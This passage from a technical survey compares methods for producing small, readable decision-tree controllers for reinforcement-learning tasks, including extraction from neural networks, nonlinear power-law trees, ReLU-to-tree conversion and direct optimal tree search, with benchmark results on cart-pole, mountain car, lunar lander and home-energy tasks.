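Late pruning removed between 9% and 47% of the leaves and usually brought the predictions closer to the oracle's. Pruning can help even though the oracle's labels contain no noise, because each leaf fits a whole formula to its share of the data, and a formula fitted to few states can be badly wrong.

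Lower prediction error didn't reliably mean higher returns. On cart-pole with the less robust oracle, the error fell by almost two thirds while the return stayed near 20, about what random actions achieve. On acrobat, late pruning helped with one oracle and hurt with the other. Early pruning hardly changed the number of leaves on cart-pole or acrobat. On mountain car with the less robust oracle, it removed more than a third of the leaves, but the error rose.

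Green and Sheppard advise skipping early pruning and comparing the late-pruned tree with the unpruned one on new data. This is sensible, but only the mountain-car trees from the robust oracle came close to the oracle's return, so the experiment provides little evidence about how pruning affects a tree that already works well.

### One solution for each level of complexity

All these limits require the user to choose a number before knowing how much it will reduce performance. Some methods instead return a series of solutions, from the simplest to the most complex, and let the user choose afterwards. The series is a Pareto front if each solution performs better than every simpler one.

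Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, produce such fronts for controllers written as formulas. Genetic programming keeps a population of candidate formulas, recombines parts of the better ones, alters some of their constants, and repeats this for many generations. They test each candidate by running it on a system model learned from logged data, and return the best formula found at each level of complexity.

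A formula's complexity score is the sum of the weights of its parts, and parts that are harder to read have higher weights. Each variable, constant, plus sign or multiplication adds 1, each division adds 2, and each "if" adds 5, so "2 × angle + velocity" scores 5. The people who will use the controller can change these weights if they find some parts easier to read than others.

On mountain car, a formula with a complexity score of 1, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, was enough to reach the top of the hill. More complex formulas only got there sooner. On cart-pole, formulas scoring below 5 did much worse than a neural network on the learned model, while those scoring 13 or more came close to it. Their median penalty was 27.5 or less, compared with 27.1 for the network, which would have a complexity score of 2,471. A user can see from this front that there is little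 to gain beyond a score of 13.

Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming to copy the neural network's actions, which is closer to rule extraction. The copies did almost as well as the directly optimised formulas on mountain car, worse at almost every level of complexity on cart-pole, and very badly on a harder industrial benchmark. This is evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence against extraction in general, because the copies learned only from states on the network's own runs and their errors were weighted by size instead of consequences. DAgger and VIPER were designed to fix these problems.

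*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) applied similar methods to fuzzy rules on cart-pole. A state can partly satisfy a fuzzy rule, and the controller blends the outputs of all the rules, so even a few rules can give smooth actions. A two-rule controller had a penalty of 2.72 on the real task, and allowing four or six rules lowered the median penalty only to 2.69. A different two-rule controller that used three of the four variables had a penalty of 3.30, so leaving out that variable raised the penalty much more than limiting the controller to two rules.

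Cost-complexity pruning gives a comparable series of trees, which get smaller as the penalty per leaf rises. It takes little computation because the whole series comes from one large tree, but every tree in the series except the final single leaf has the same condition at the root. If the large tree tests the room temperature first, pruning cannot produce the two-rule tree that tests the attic pipe. Genetic programming can start afresh at each level of complexity, but it has to test many thousands of candidates.

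## Fewer rules with more complex conditions

A limit on the number of rules does the most damage when the oracle's decisions depend on several variables at once. Suppose a controller turns the heating on whenever

indoor temperature + 0.2 × outdoor temperature ≤ 20

On a graph of the two temperatures, the boundary between "on" and "off" is a slanted line. A condition on a single variable can only produce a horizontal or vertical line, so CART has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase.

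Suppose the states are spread evenly over indoor temperatures from 18 to 22 °C and outdoor temperatures from −10 to 10 °C. A tree can divide the outdoor range into k equal bands and use one indoor threshold in each. The tree then has 2k rules and is wrong for 1/(4k) of the states. Five bands give 10 rules and 95% fidelity, but 99% fidelity takes 25 bands and 50 rules. If the boundary also depended on wind speed, the bands would become a grid over outdoor temperature and wind speed, and 25 divisions of each would take 1,250 rules.

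A tree that can test the weighted sum directly needs one condition and two rules. Such trees are called oblique trees. Nonlinear conditions can follow curved boundaries. Both kinds of condition move complexity out of the tree's structure and into the conditions themselves, as Trepan's m-of-n splits do.

Dhebar and Deb (2020), in *Interpretable Rule Discovery Through Bilevel Optimization of Split-Rules of Nonlinear Decision Trees*, compared nonlinear trees with CART on artificial data with two variables. The figures are averages over 50 runs:

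| Boundary | CART: conditions | CART: accuracy | Nonlinear tree: conditions | Nonlinear tree: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted line | 14.5 | 90.3% | 1.0 | 99.6% |
| Curve | 11.5 | 95.0% | 1.0 | 99.8% |
| Slanted strip between two areas of the other class | 31.3 | 88.7% | 1.2 | 98.9% |

These tests favor the nonlinear trees because the boundaries have exactly the form that their conditions can express, and all the points lie close to those boundaries. CART also had only 140 training points. An oracle could supply more, which would make CART's staircase more accurate but also longer.

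On less favourable data, the total amount to read may not fall. One of Dhebar and Deb's tasks was to recognise the best solutions to an optimisation problem. The pruned nonlinear trees averaged 1.6 conditions and CART's trees averaged 21.2, with almost the same accuracy, but both kinds of tree mentioned variables about 21 times in total.

Weighted sums can also be too simple. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a small oblique tree scored about 60% on a classification task where a neural network scored about 98%.

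### The power-law condition

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, used the same kind of tree to extract rules from controllers. The condition at each internal node has the form

c + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃ ≤ 0

Each B is a power term, meaning a product of variables raised to whole-number powers, such as x₁x₂ or x₁/x₂². The constant c and the weights w lie between −1 and 1. An alternative form uses an absolute value:

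|c + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + w₃B₃| ≤ d

This holds in a strip between two boundaries, which would otherwise take two conditions.

Negative powers cause trouble when a variable is zero, so Dhebar and colleagues first rescale every variable:

scaled value = 1 + (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum come from the logged states, so every logged value ends up between 1 and 2.

The user controls complexity with four main settings:

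- the number of power terms per condition (three in the classification tests)
- the allowed exponents (whole numbers from −3 to 3)
- an impurity limit for the two groups that a condition produces (0.05 in the classification tests)
- the maximum depth of the tree (five in the classification tests, three or six for the lunar lander described below)

Capping the number of power terms only loosely limits a condition's complexity, because each term can contain every variable. With eight variables, three terms can contain up to 24 variable appearances. Dhebar and Deb therefore also offer a setting that caps the number of variables in each term, though it imposes no cap by default.

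### One search for the formula, another for its weights

CART can try every threshold, but there are too many possible formulas to try them all. With four variables, three terms and seven possible exponents, there are 7¹², or about 14 billion, ways to fill in the exponents alone. Dhebar and Deb divide the problem between two nested searches.

The upper search chooses the exponents and decides whether to use the absolute value. It looks for the formula with the fewest non-zero exponents, which is the number of times that variables appear. For each candidate, the lower search finds the weights and constants that minimise the Gini impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by size as in CART. A candidate is acceptable only if this impurity is within the limit. In short, the method solves

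minimise the number of non-zero exponents, subject to impurity ≤ 0.05

For the heating controller, a formula that contains only the indoor temperature has one non-zero exponent. Its best threshold, 20 °C, mislabels a quarter of each group and gives an impurity of 0.375, so the formula is unacceptable. A weighted sum of the two temperatures has two non-zero exponents and can reach an impurity of 0. The upper search therefore ranks it above any longer formula.

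A single search over exponents and weights could discard a good formula because its weights were poor. Nesting the searches avoids this, since the upper search evaluates each formula only with the best weights the lower search can find.

Both searches use genetic algorithms, which work much like Hein and colleagues' genetic programming. The upper search starts with single-variable formulas and lets them grow. When it alters an exponent, it sets the exponent to zero three times out of four, which keeps formulas short. With Dhebar and Deb's settings and four variables, it tries about 4,000 formulas with up to 2,500 sets of weights each, which takes up to about 10 million impurity calculations per node. CART needs fewer than 40,000 for 10,000 states with four variables.

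The search favours short formulas only among those that meet the impurity limit. Among the rest, it ranks the one with the lowest impurity first, however long it is. At a node where no formula meets the limit, the chosen formula may therefore be long and still leave groups with mixed actions, which the next level has to split again.

Once the tree is complete, Dhebar and Deb prune conditions as long as this costs little training accuracy.

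### Keeping the top layers and re-tuning them

The tree so far is a copy of the oracle, fitted to 10,000 states from the oracle's own runs. Instead of collecting new states with the tree in control, as DAgger does, Dhebar and colleagues adjust the tree directly for return:

1. Keep only the top layers of the tree and turn the nodes at the cut into leaves.
2. Fix the exponents and the arrangement of the nodes.
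3. Treat the weights and constants of all remaining conditions as one list of numbers.
4. Score each list by the average return of 20 runs with the tree in control.
5. Improve the list with a genetic algorithm for 30 generations, starting from a population that includes the original tree.

Steps 2 to 5 don't query the oracle. They need a simulator and a reward function, and they can make the tree behave less like the controller it was extracted from.

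### Cart-pole and mountain car

Dhebar and colleagues call the condition at each node a "rule". If "rule" instead means a whole path from root to leaf, a tree with n conditions has n + 1 rules.

On cart-pole, their trees averaged 1.3 conditions and a fidelity of about 92%. The tree they ran in closed loop completed every run with the full return of 200, without re-tuning. Results depended on the size of the log, and a tree built from only 500 states had a fidelity of 80% and completed 51% of its runs.

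One of the cart-pole trees has a single condition. With p for the position of the cart, a for the angle of the pole and r for the pole's rate of rotation, all scaled, it pushes left if

|0.67 − 0.18p/a² − 0.63/r²| ≤ 0.24

and otherwise pushes right. The cart's velocity does not appear.

In mountain car, the controller can push left, push right or do nothing. The oracle is a table of 151,941 numbers. One extracted tree replaces it with two conditions on the scaled position x and velocity v:

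A: |0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| ≤ 0.36

B: |1.39 − 0.28x² − 0.30v²| ≤ 0.53

The rules are:

- If A is false, push left.
- If A is true and B is false, do nothing.
- If A and B are both true, push right.

This tree disagrees with the oracle in about 8.1% of states, yet it gets the car up the hill in 99.8% of runs. Most of the disagreements fall in a region where the oracle's actions look scattered. A smooth boundary cannot reproduce these actions, but doing so is apparently not necessary to get the car up the hill.

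A much simpler rule than these formulas also solves the task. Hein and colleagues found that pushing the car in the direction it is already moving gets it up the hill. Conditions A and B are useful mainly for understanding what this particular oracle does.

### The lunar lander

The lunar lander is a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four actions (fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing). The oracle is a network with 4,996 parameters. Dhebar and colleagues extracted a tree with 26 conditions, cut it off at several depths and re-tuned each version:

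| Conditions | Rules | Runs completed before re-tuning | Runs completed after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 48% | −1,676 | −134 |
| 4 | 5 | 51% | 96% | 43 | 231 |
| 7 | 8 | 82% | 99% | 54 | 235 |
| 13 | 14 | 79% | 93% | 56 | 183 |
| 26 | 27 | 93% | 94% | 169 | 215 |

The network completed 94% of its runs with a return of 247. The smallest tree has two conditions and only three leaves, so it cannot use all four actions. With four conditions, re-tuning nearly doubles the share of completed runs, to slightly above the network's. The network still has a higher return than any tree.

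After re-tuning, the two largest trees did worse than the tree with seven conditions. A larger tree could usually reproduce a smaller one by making its extra conditions always true, so the search probably failed to find good weights for so many conditions in 30 generations. The sweep used only one extracted tree and one network, so the best size could differ for another controller.

Dhebar and colleagues repeated the procedure and got a different tree with four conditions. This tree brought the craft close to the landing pad, but the craft usually hovered there until time ran out. The craft landed after they re-tuned the tree.

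The choice of training states also made a large difference. A tree of depth six trained on states logged in their natural proportions had a fidelity of 82% but completed only 48% of runs. One trained on a balanced log, with roughly the same number of states for each action, had a fidelity of 72% and completed 93% of runs. The fidelity figures may not be strictly comparable if the test states also had different proportions. A balanced log gives rare actions more influence on the tree, and a rare action can determine whether the craft lands.

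### Whether anyone can read the formulas

Here is the root condition of that second four-condition tree, before re-tuning:

|0.83 − 0.23x₀/(x₂x₆x₇) − x₆/x₁ − 0.79x₆²/(x₀x₁)| ≤ 0.85

The variables are horizontal position (x₀), height (x₁), horizontal velocity (x₂) and whether the left and right legs touch the ground (x₆ and x₇). A person with a calculator can check whether the condition holds, but would find it very hard to see from the formula what would happen if the craft drifted a little faster. Some of the operations have no physical meaning. For example, the scaled leg variable is 1 in the air and 2 on the ground, so squaring it only changes the 2 to a 4.

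Even the single cart-pole condition is easy to misread. Dhebar and colleagues say that when the pole is falling to the left, with a and r both close to 1, the condition always holds and the tree pushes left. But at a = 1 and r = 1, the condition reduces to |0.04 − 0.18p| ≤ 0.24, which fails when the cart is far enough to the right that p exceeds about 1.56, and the tree then pushes right.

The scaling also hides a fault outside the logged range. The logged angles run from −0.05 to 0.10 radians, so a pole leaning about 11° to the left has a scaled angle of 0. Near that angle, p/a² becomes very large, the condition fails, and the tree pushes right although the pole leans left. The tree still completes every run because it keeps the pole well away from this angle, but a strong gust of wind might push the pole there.

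Counting variables does not reveal such problems. In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) argue that richer conditions make rule sets easier to understand because fewer rules can express the same behaviour. Their conditions are simpler than power laws, since each compares one variable, possibly multiplied by a coefficient or raised to a power, with a constant or one other variable. But they judge simplicity by counting parameters and decision points, and by that count the cart-pole formula looks simpler than a dozen plain thresholds. Finding out which is easier to use would require testing both with readers.

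A user who wants a slanted boundary without the most complicated formulas can restrict the exponents to 0 and 1. This rules out division and powers, leaving sums and products of variables. Limiting each term to one variable then gives an ordinary weighted sum.

### What re-tuning does to the explanation

Before re-tuning, a nonlinear tree's fidelity indicates how well it describes the oracle, but the re-tuned tree may no longer describe the oracle. In the second lunar-lander tree, re-tuning hardly changed two of the four conditions, but it cut one coefficient at the root from 0.79 to 0.12. In another condition, it cut a coefficient from 0.16 to 0.0013, which almost removes the term.

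A simulated robot arm shows how far the tree can move. The arm has five links and one motor, which can turn either way or apply no torque, and the task is to raise the tip to a given height. The extracted tree had four conditions, and such trees had a fidelity of about 69%. After re-tuning, it completed 96% of runs, compared with 89% for the network. Over 10,000 steps it chose one direction 7,736 times, the other 2,264 times, and "no torque" never. Dhebar and colleagues removed the branches it never used, which left one condition on two of the ten variables:

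x₉ ≤ ∛(1.885 − 0.115/x₁³)

Here x₁ is the scaled angle of the second link and x₉ is the scaled rotation speed of the last joint. This tree completed 99% of runs.

Dhebar and colleagues present the condition as a simple interpretation of the control strategy. The condition describes a strategy that works, but the evidence that the network uses the same strategy is weak. The network's torque jumped erratically, while the tree's changed smoothly. Dhebar and colleagues measured fidelity only before re-tuning, and it was already low then.

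Another result from the robot arm suggests that a re-tuned tree takes little more than its structure from the oracle. Dhebar and colleagues replaced the lower search with a faster method, which cut the time to extract a tree from about 18 minutes to 15 seconds. The resulting tree fitted the training states less well, but after re-tuning it completed almost as many runs as one from the slower search. This is acceptable if the tree will replace the controller, but someone who wants to explain the controller should use the tree from before re-tuning or measure fidelity again afterwards.

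### Turning a ReLU network into a tree

Some neural networks are equivalent to decision trees whose conditions are weighted sums, though these trees are usually enormous. Many networks use ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. Once we know which neurons are active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) gives an algorithm that uses this fact to build a tree, testing one neuron at each level.

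Orfanos gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons, which compute

- h₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
- h₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
- h₃ = 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

The output is 1.4 − 2.0 ReLU(h₁) − 2.4 ReLU(h₂) + 1.2 ReLU(h₃). For the input x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the last neuron is active. The output on this path is therefore 1.4 + 1.2h₃, or

1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84

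which gives 3.5, exactly as the network does. In tree form, this is the rule "if h₁ ≤ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0 and h₃ > 0, then return 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84".

Neurons in deeper layers work the same way, because on any one path their inputs are linear formulas of the original variables. Orfanos proves that the tree and the network give the same output for every input, including states missing from the logs. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents a similar conversion for controllers that choose the action with the highest output.

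The tree can become very large. Each neuron adds a level, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ paths. Three neurons give up to eight, but at most seven can occur here because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each would give up to 2¹²⁸ paths, a number with 39 digits. If the network chooses among several actions, the tree needs further levels to compare their outputs.

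Most of these paths never occur in practice. Orfanos converted controllers with 32 neurons into trees that could have more than four billion paths, then deleted every path that no run had used. This left about 240 to 6,200 paths, depending on the task. The pruned trees are no longer exact and are still far too long to read.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, suggest starting with a network small enough to convert into a tree. For a version of mountain car with a continuous force, Orfanos trained a network with one hidden neuron. Its tree has a single condition, which depends almost entirely on velocity, so Orfanos simplified the tree by hand to "if the velocity is at most 0, push left, otherwise push right". The return fell from 92.8 to 92.2, still above the 90 that counts as solving the task. This method trains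 a new, readable controller but doesn't explain an existing one.

Orfanos proposes AugTree, a compromise that works with an existing network. It collects states with DAgger and gives CART the weighted sums from the network's first hidden layer as extra variables. CART still tests one variable at a time, but that variable can now be one of these sums, which makes the split slanted. The search takes little more computation than usual because CART doesn't have to find the weights.

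On the lunar lander, AugTree solved the task at depth two, which means at most four rules, the minimum for four actions. VIPER needed depth eight, which allows up to 256. Orfanos then simplified one of the small trees further by refitting its lower conditions:

- On one side of the root, fire the main engine if 0.45 × height + vertical velocity is at most −0.02, and otherwise fire the left engine.
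- On the other side, do nothing if either leg touches the ground, and otherwise fire the right engine.

This tree's return was 246.8, at least as high as that of the power laws for the same task, although the two studies used different oracles. Its lower conditions are far easier to follow than the power laws. The root is harder to interpret because it is a weighted sum of all eight variables, and Orfanos can only suggest that it perhaps reflects the craft's horizontal position.

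Exact conversion and AugTree both have to read the network's weights, whereas nonlinear trees need only the oracle's actions.

Conditions can also compare two formulas instead of one formula with a threshold. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) uses such splits for continuous outputs and shows that each split acts like a single ReLU neuron. A tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ linear pieces, so the user can limit the size from the start instead of letting a network determine it.

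### When the input is an image

Conditions on individual pixels do not help a reader understand a controller, no matter how they combine the pixels. A controller that receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, and what each pixel represents changes when objects on the screen move. Extraction therefore needs a step that turns the image into a few variables. VIPER and INTERPRETER used the positions of objects.

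Another option is to let a network choose the variables. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, do this for Atari games. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) reduces the frames to 16 numbers. They then apply an extended version of SILVER, a method that looks for the states where a controller switches from one action to another:

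1. For each logged state, calculate how much each of the 16 numbers contributes to the controller's choice. The measure is the Shapley value, the average change in the output when that number becomes known, over all orders in which the numbers could become known.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, according to these contributions.
3. Find a point on the boundary between each pair of clusters and map it back to a state.
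4. Ask the controller for its action in that state.
5. Fit a tree or a regression formula to the labelled boundary states.

The original SILVER handled only two actions and inferred the labels from the clusters. With more actions, a boundary point can lie near several clusters at once, so Qian and Zhao added the query in step 4.

Concentrating on boundaries makes sense when examples are few, because states deep inside a region add little information about where its edge lies. But the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man form only 36 pairs, so each tree learns from 36 states. That is very few for 16 variables, and the oracle could easily label more.

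The variables are a more serious problem. One tree begins with the condition "Feature12 ≤ 14173.283". The tree is short, and a reader can follow it to the correct leaf, but nobody knows what the twelfth feature measures. The complexity has moved again, from the conditions into the network that computes their variables.

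## Searching for the best tree of a given size without a controller to copy

Extraction starts with an existing controller, and the size limit determines how much of its behaviour the tree can reproduce. The alternative is to choose a size and search for the tree of that size that controls the system best, without a controller to copy.

The argument for searching without a controller to copy is that the best small copy of a large controller may not be the best small controller. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse by a short route that winds between the shelves or by a longer route along the wall. A neural network takes the short route, for a return of 100. Following that route takes 20 rules, and a robot that misses a turn gets stuck and gets a return of 0. The wall route takes three rules and has a return of 90. With a limit of four rules, a tree that copies the network starts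 along the short route and gets stuck at the first turn it has no rule for, while the best four-rule controller follows the wall.

VIPER's weights don't solve this. Where the routes split, the network's action values are 100 for the shelves and 90 for the wall, but both are calculated as if the network will make every later decision. The shelves are worth 0 if the four-rule tree makes those decisions instead.

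### Putting the task and the tree into one program

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) formulates the whole search as a single mixed-integer linear program. A solver maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and some of the variables can only be 0 or 1. The task has to be a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the user has to supply the reward and the probability of each next state for every state and action.

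Part of the program describes the task. Its variables x(s, a) count how often the controller takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The objective is the return:

maximise the sum over all states and actions of x(s, a) × expected reward

For each state, the visits have to balance:

visits to s = chance of starting in s + γ × expected arrivals in s

Suppose a house is either cold or warm and starts cold. It is warm after a step with the heating on and cold after a step with it off. If the controller heats only when the house is cold and γ is 0.9, x(cold, on) is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and x(warm, off) is about 4.74. If the reward is −1 for each step of heating and 2 for each warm step, the return is about 4.2.

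The rest of the program restricts the controller to a tree, using variables that are all 0 or 1:

- For each internal node, b marks which variable and threshold the node tests. Exactly one combination is allowed.
- For each state and node, d gives the branch the state would take there (0 for left, 1 for right). It follows directly from b.
- For each leaf, c marks the leaf's one action.
- For each state, π marks the one action the tree takes.

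A constraint for each combination of state, leaf and action ties these together. For a leaf that lies left of the root and then right of the next node, the constraint for the action "on" is

(1 − d₁) + d₂ + c(on) − 2 ≤ π(on)

If the state reaches this leaf and the leaf's action is "on", the left side equals 1, so the tree must take "on" in that state. Otherwise the left side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. Finally, the constraint x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a)/(1 − γ) prevents the controller from taking an action that the tree doesn't choose.

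The program needs no penalty on tree size because it contains only the nodes the user allows, which at depth 3 are seven internal nodes and eight leaves. The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that depth. When the best tree's return equals the bound, the solver has proved that no tree of that depth is better.

### Results against VIPER at equal size

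Vos and Verwer compared this method with VIPER on 13 small problems, with trees of depth 3 and a limit of two hours. VIPER had ideal oracles, since Vos and Verwer had solved every problem exactly and gave it the true action values. The search scored higher on eight problems, the same on three and lower on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven. In this selection of the results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size:

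| Problem | States | VIPER | Direct search | Proved optimal for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Robot in a 3D grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

The large frozen lake resembles the warehouse. The player has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. VIPER used some of its eight leaves on the right-hand side of the lake, which the oracle often visits but the small tree hardly ever reaches. It then had too few remaining to avoid the holes on the left.

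VIPER's lower score on XOR comes from CART's greedy search, although Vos and Verwer attribute VIPER's lower scores to imitation itself. The right action in XOR depends on two variables jointly, as with the corridor light and its two switches. A tree of depth 3 can match the best policy, so a good copy was possible, but CART failed to find it. The comparison therefore combines losses from copying with losses from growing a tree greedily.

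A proof of optimality also shows how much the size limit lowers the score. On the small lake, no tree of depth 3 can score more than 0.96, so the limit accounts for only 0.04 of VIPER's shortfall. In the 3D grid, an exact copy of the optimal policy needs 68 conditions, but both methods found trees with at most seven conditions that perform equally well.

The method stops scaling at tic-tac-toe, whose 2,424 states produce 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints. After two hours, the search was still well behind VIPER, which took about 21 seconds. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the program.

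### Training a tree by gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient, which requires small changes in a parameter to cause small changes in the return, and a tree's thresholds don't meet that requirement. Vos and Verwer describe several workarounds from 2015 to 2021. Silva and colleagues (2020) soften the tree during training, so that each node mixes several variables and sends a state partly down both branches. Afterwards they harden it, keeping one variable per node and one action per leaf. The hardened tree can act differently from the one they trained. For example, if a soft node gives the indoor temperature a weight of 0.6 and the outdoor temperature 0.4, the hard node ignores the outdoor temperature.

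Likmeta and colleagues (2020) fix the tree's shape and the variable tested at each node, then adjust the remaining parameters using gradients. Topin and colleagues (2021) instead change the task so that a neural network can test whether a variable is above some threshold before acting, and its sequence of tests forms the tree.

When Vos and Verwer ran the softened trees on their 13 problems, the trees did no better than a random policy, though this result concerns only one method on small, discrete problems. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, are more positive about learning trees by reinforcement learning, including by gradient. They consider it very effective for systems on which reinforcement learning already works well, but without any guarantee about the final tree.

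### Trying every tree

Demirović and colleagues' own method tries all trees up to a given size. It needs no table of probabilities, only a simulator that returns the next state after each action. It has no controller to query. The black box is the environment, and the method evaluates each tree only by how the system responds to it.

The user first chooses a grid of thresholds, because otherwise there would be infinitely many trees. With P possible conditions and A actions, a tree of fixed shape with n conditions can take Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ forms. A heating controller with two actions and 20 thresholds for each of two temperatures has 40 possible conditions, which gives about a million trees with three conditions and 42 trillion with seven.

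One run can rule out many candidate trees at once. Suppose the root tests whether the indoor temperature is at least 18 °C, thresholds rise in steps of half a degree, and the lowest temperature in the run that met this condition was 19.3 °C. With a threshold of 18.5 or 19 °C, every state in the run would have taken the same branch and led to the same action. The system is deterministic, so the whole run would have been identical. The next threshold worth trying is 19.5 °C.

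The algorithm tries every combination of lower conditions and leaf actions before it changes the root, and it tracks the lowest qualifying temperature over all those runs. If that temperature is still 19.3 °C, it skips the root thresholds 18.5 and 19 °C and all the trees that use them. In a tree with three conditions, each skipped root threshold removes 40² × 2⁴ = 25,600 trees. If no state met the condition, the algorithm can skip all the higher thresholds for that variable.

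It also abandons a run as soon as the run can no longer beat the best one so far. Shorter runs contain fewer states, which leaves larger gaps between the observed values and allows more skipping. For trees of depth 2, Demirović and colleagues counted how many trees the search had to run:

| System | No skipping | Skipping, one starting state | Skipping, 100 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.2 million | 49,000 | 88,000 |
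| Mountain car | 518,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Pendulum | 845,000 | 126,000 | 205,000 |

Using a hundred starting states adds little computing time because the search judges a tree by its worst run and rejects it after the first run that does too badly.

Search time rises quickly with finer grids and deeper trees. For mountain car at depth 3, the average time rose from 6 seconds with five thresholds per variable to 446 seconds with 20. Cart-pole times were erratic, averaging 1,420 seconds with 10 thresholds but only 10 seconds with 15. The finer grid happened to include a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps, and the search could stop because it found this tree early.

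The result is the smallest of the best trees, but only for the chosen thresholds and starting states. The tree could fail from a starting state outside the list. The method also doesn't work for random systems, because the same actions could lead to a different run.

### Improving the tree in rounds

Randomness is no obstacle to Vos and Verwer's program, but a large number of states is. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, keep the table of probabilities and split the search into rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then looks for a new tree that maximises

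the sum over all states of weight × (expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state)

The reward and the next state depend on the new tree's action, while the values come from the old tree.

In the single program, the visits to each state depend on the visits to all the others. With the old values fixed, each state's term depends only on the tree, so the solver needs to branch only on the tree's conditions and leaf actions. The number of these choices does not grow with the number of states as it does in the single program. For a partly specified tree, the solver assigns each state the best leaf that state could still reach and adds up the terms. If the total is below that of the best tree so far, the solver discards every completion of the partial tree. It can also evaluate many states in parallel.

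On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, the standard solver took 11,528 seconds to finish one round, and SPOT's search took 16 seconds on 10 processor cores. On a network-sharing protocol with 7,958 states, SPOT took 43 seconds, while the standard solver hadn't finished after four hours. Neither method finished a round on tic-tac-toe or on a game in which a tiger chases an antelope.

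The returns improved less consistently than the times. Xiong and colleagues gave each method an hour at depth 3. They also tried a warm start, in which SPOT begins with a tree that Vos and Verwer's method found in five minutes. The table gives normalised returns:

| Problem | States | Vos and Verwer's method | SPOT | SPOT with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
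| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| Wireless network | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network sharing | 7,958 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Without the warm start, SPOT scored lower than the older method on four of nine problems. At depth 4 it scored higher on seven of nine, clearly so on FireWire (0.64 against −0.01) and the wireless network (1.00 against 0.38). SPOT can process the largest problem, but no tree it found there scored noticeably above 0.

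Working in rounds also weakens the guarantee. SPOT is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy, which a user who wants very few rules can't assume. Otherwise, it can get stuck at a tree that no single round improves. It does avoid the mistake in the warehouse, because its values come from a tree of the same size and not from an oracle with abilities the tree lacks. In the experiments, each round also left about half of the tree's parameters unchanged and stopped after five minutes, so not every round found the best available tree.

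### Evolving small trees for home energy

TreeC doesn't prove that its trees are optimal, which lets it work with detailed simulators. Ruddick (2026) developed it in *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems* to control batteries, heat pumps and car chargers. Earlier researchers had trained trees to copy a predictive controller or a neural network for such tasks. Ruddick objects that a tree may be badly suited to copying the original's behaviour but perform well by behaving differently.

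A tree with 20 conditions becomes a list of 61 numbers: a variable and a threshold for each condition, and an action for each of the 21 leaves. An evolutionary algorithm improves these lists, scoring each tree by running it in a simulator over the same period. Ruddick repeats the search five times, because separate searches end at different trees, and keeps the best result. Pruning then removes every leaf that no state reached. A later version also removes leaves that contribute very little to the result. The published trees have at most four conditions.

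In one benchmark, the controllers ran a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels under six combinations of season and electricity tariff. The table shows how far each type of controller was from the best result, on average. Discomfort is in degree-hours outside the comfort range over two weeks:

| Controller | Extra cost per m² | Extra discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive control with reinforcement learning | €0.018 | 3.4 |
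| TreeC | €0.033 | 0.4 |
| Predictive control | €0.037 | 2.9 |
| Conventional controller | €0.208 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | €0.266 | 24.4 |

The predictive controllers even had perfect forecasts. The reinforcement-learning figures are averages over many variants, some very poor, but TreeC also beat the variant with the same inputs and actions. Its trees mostly held the house at about 21.2 °C, slightly above the minimum for comfort, which suggests the task was easy for a small tree.

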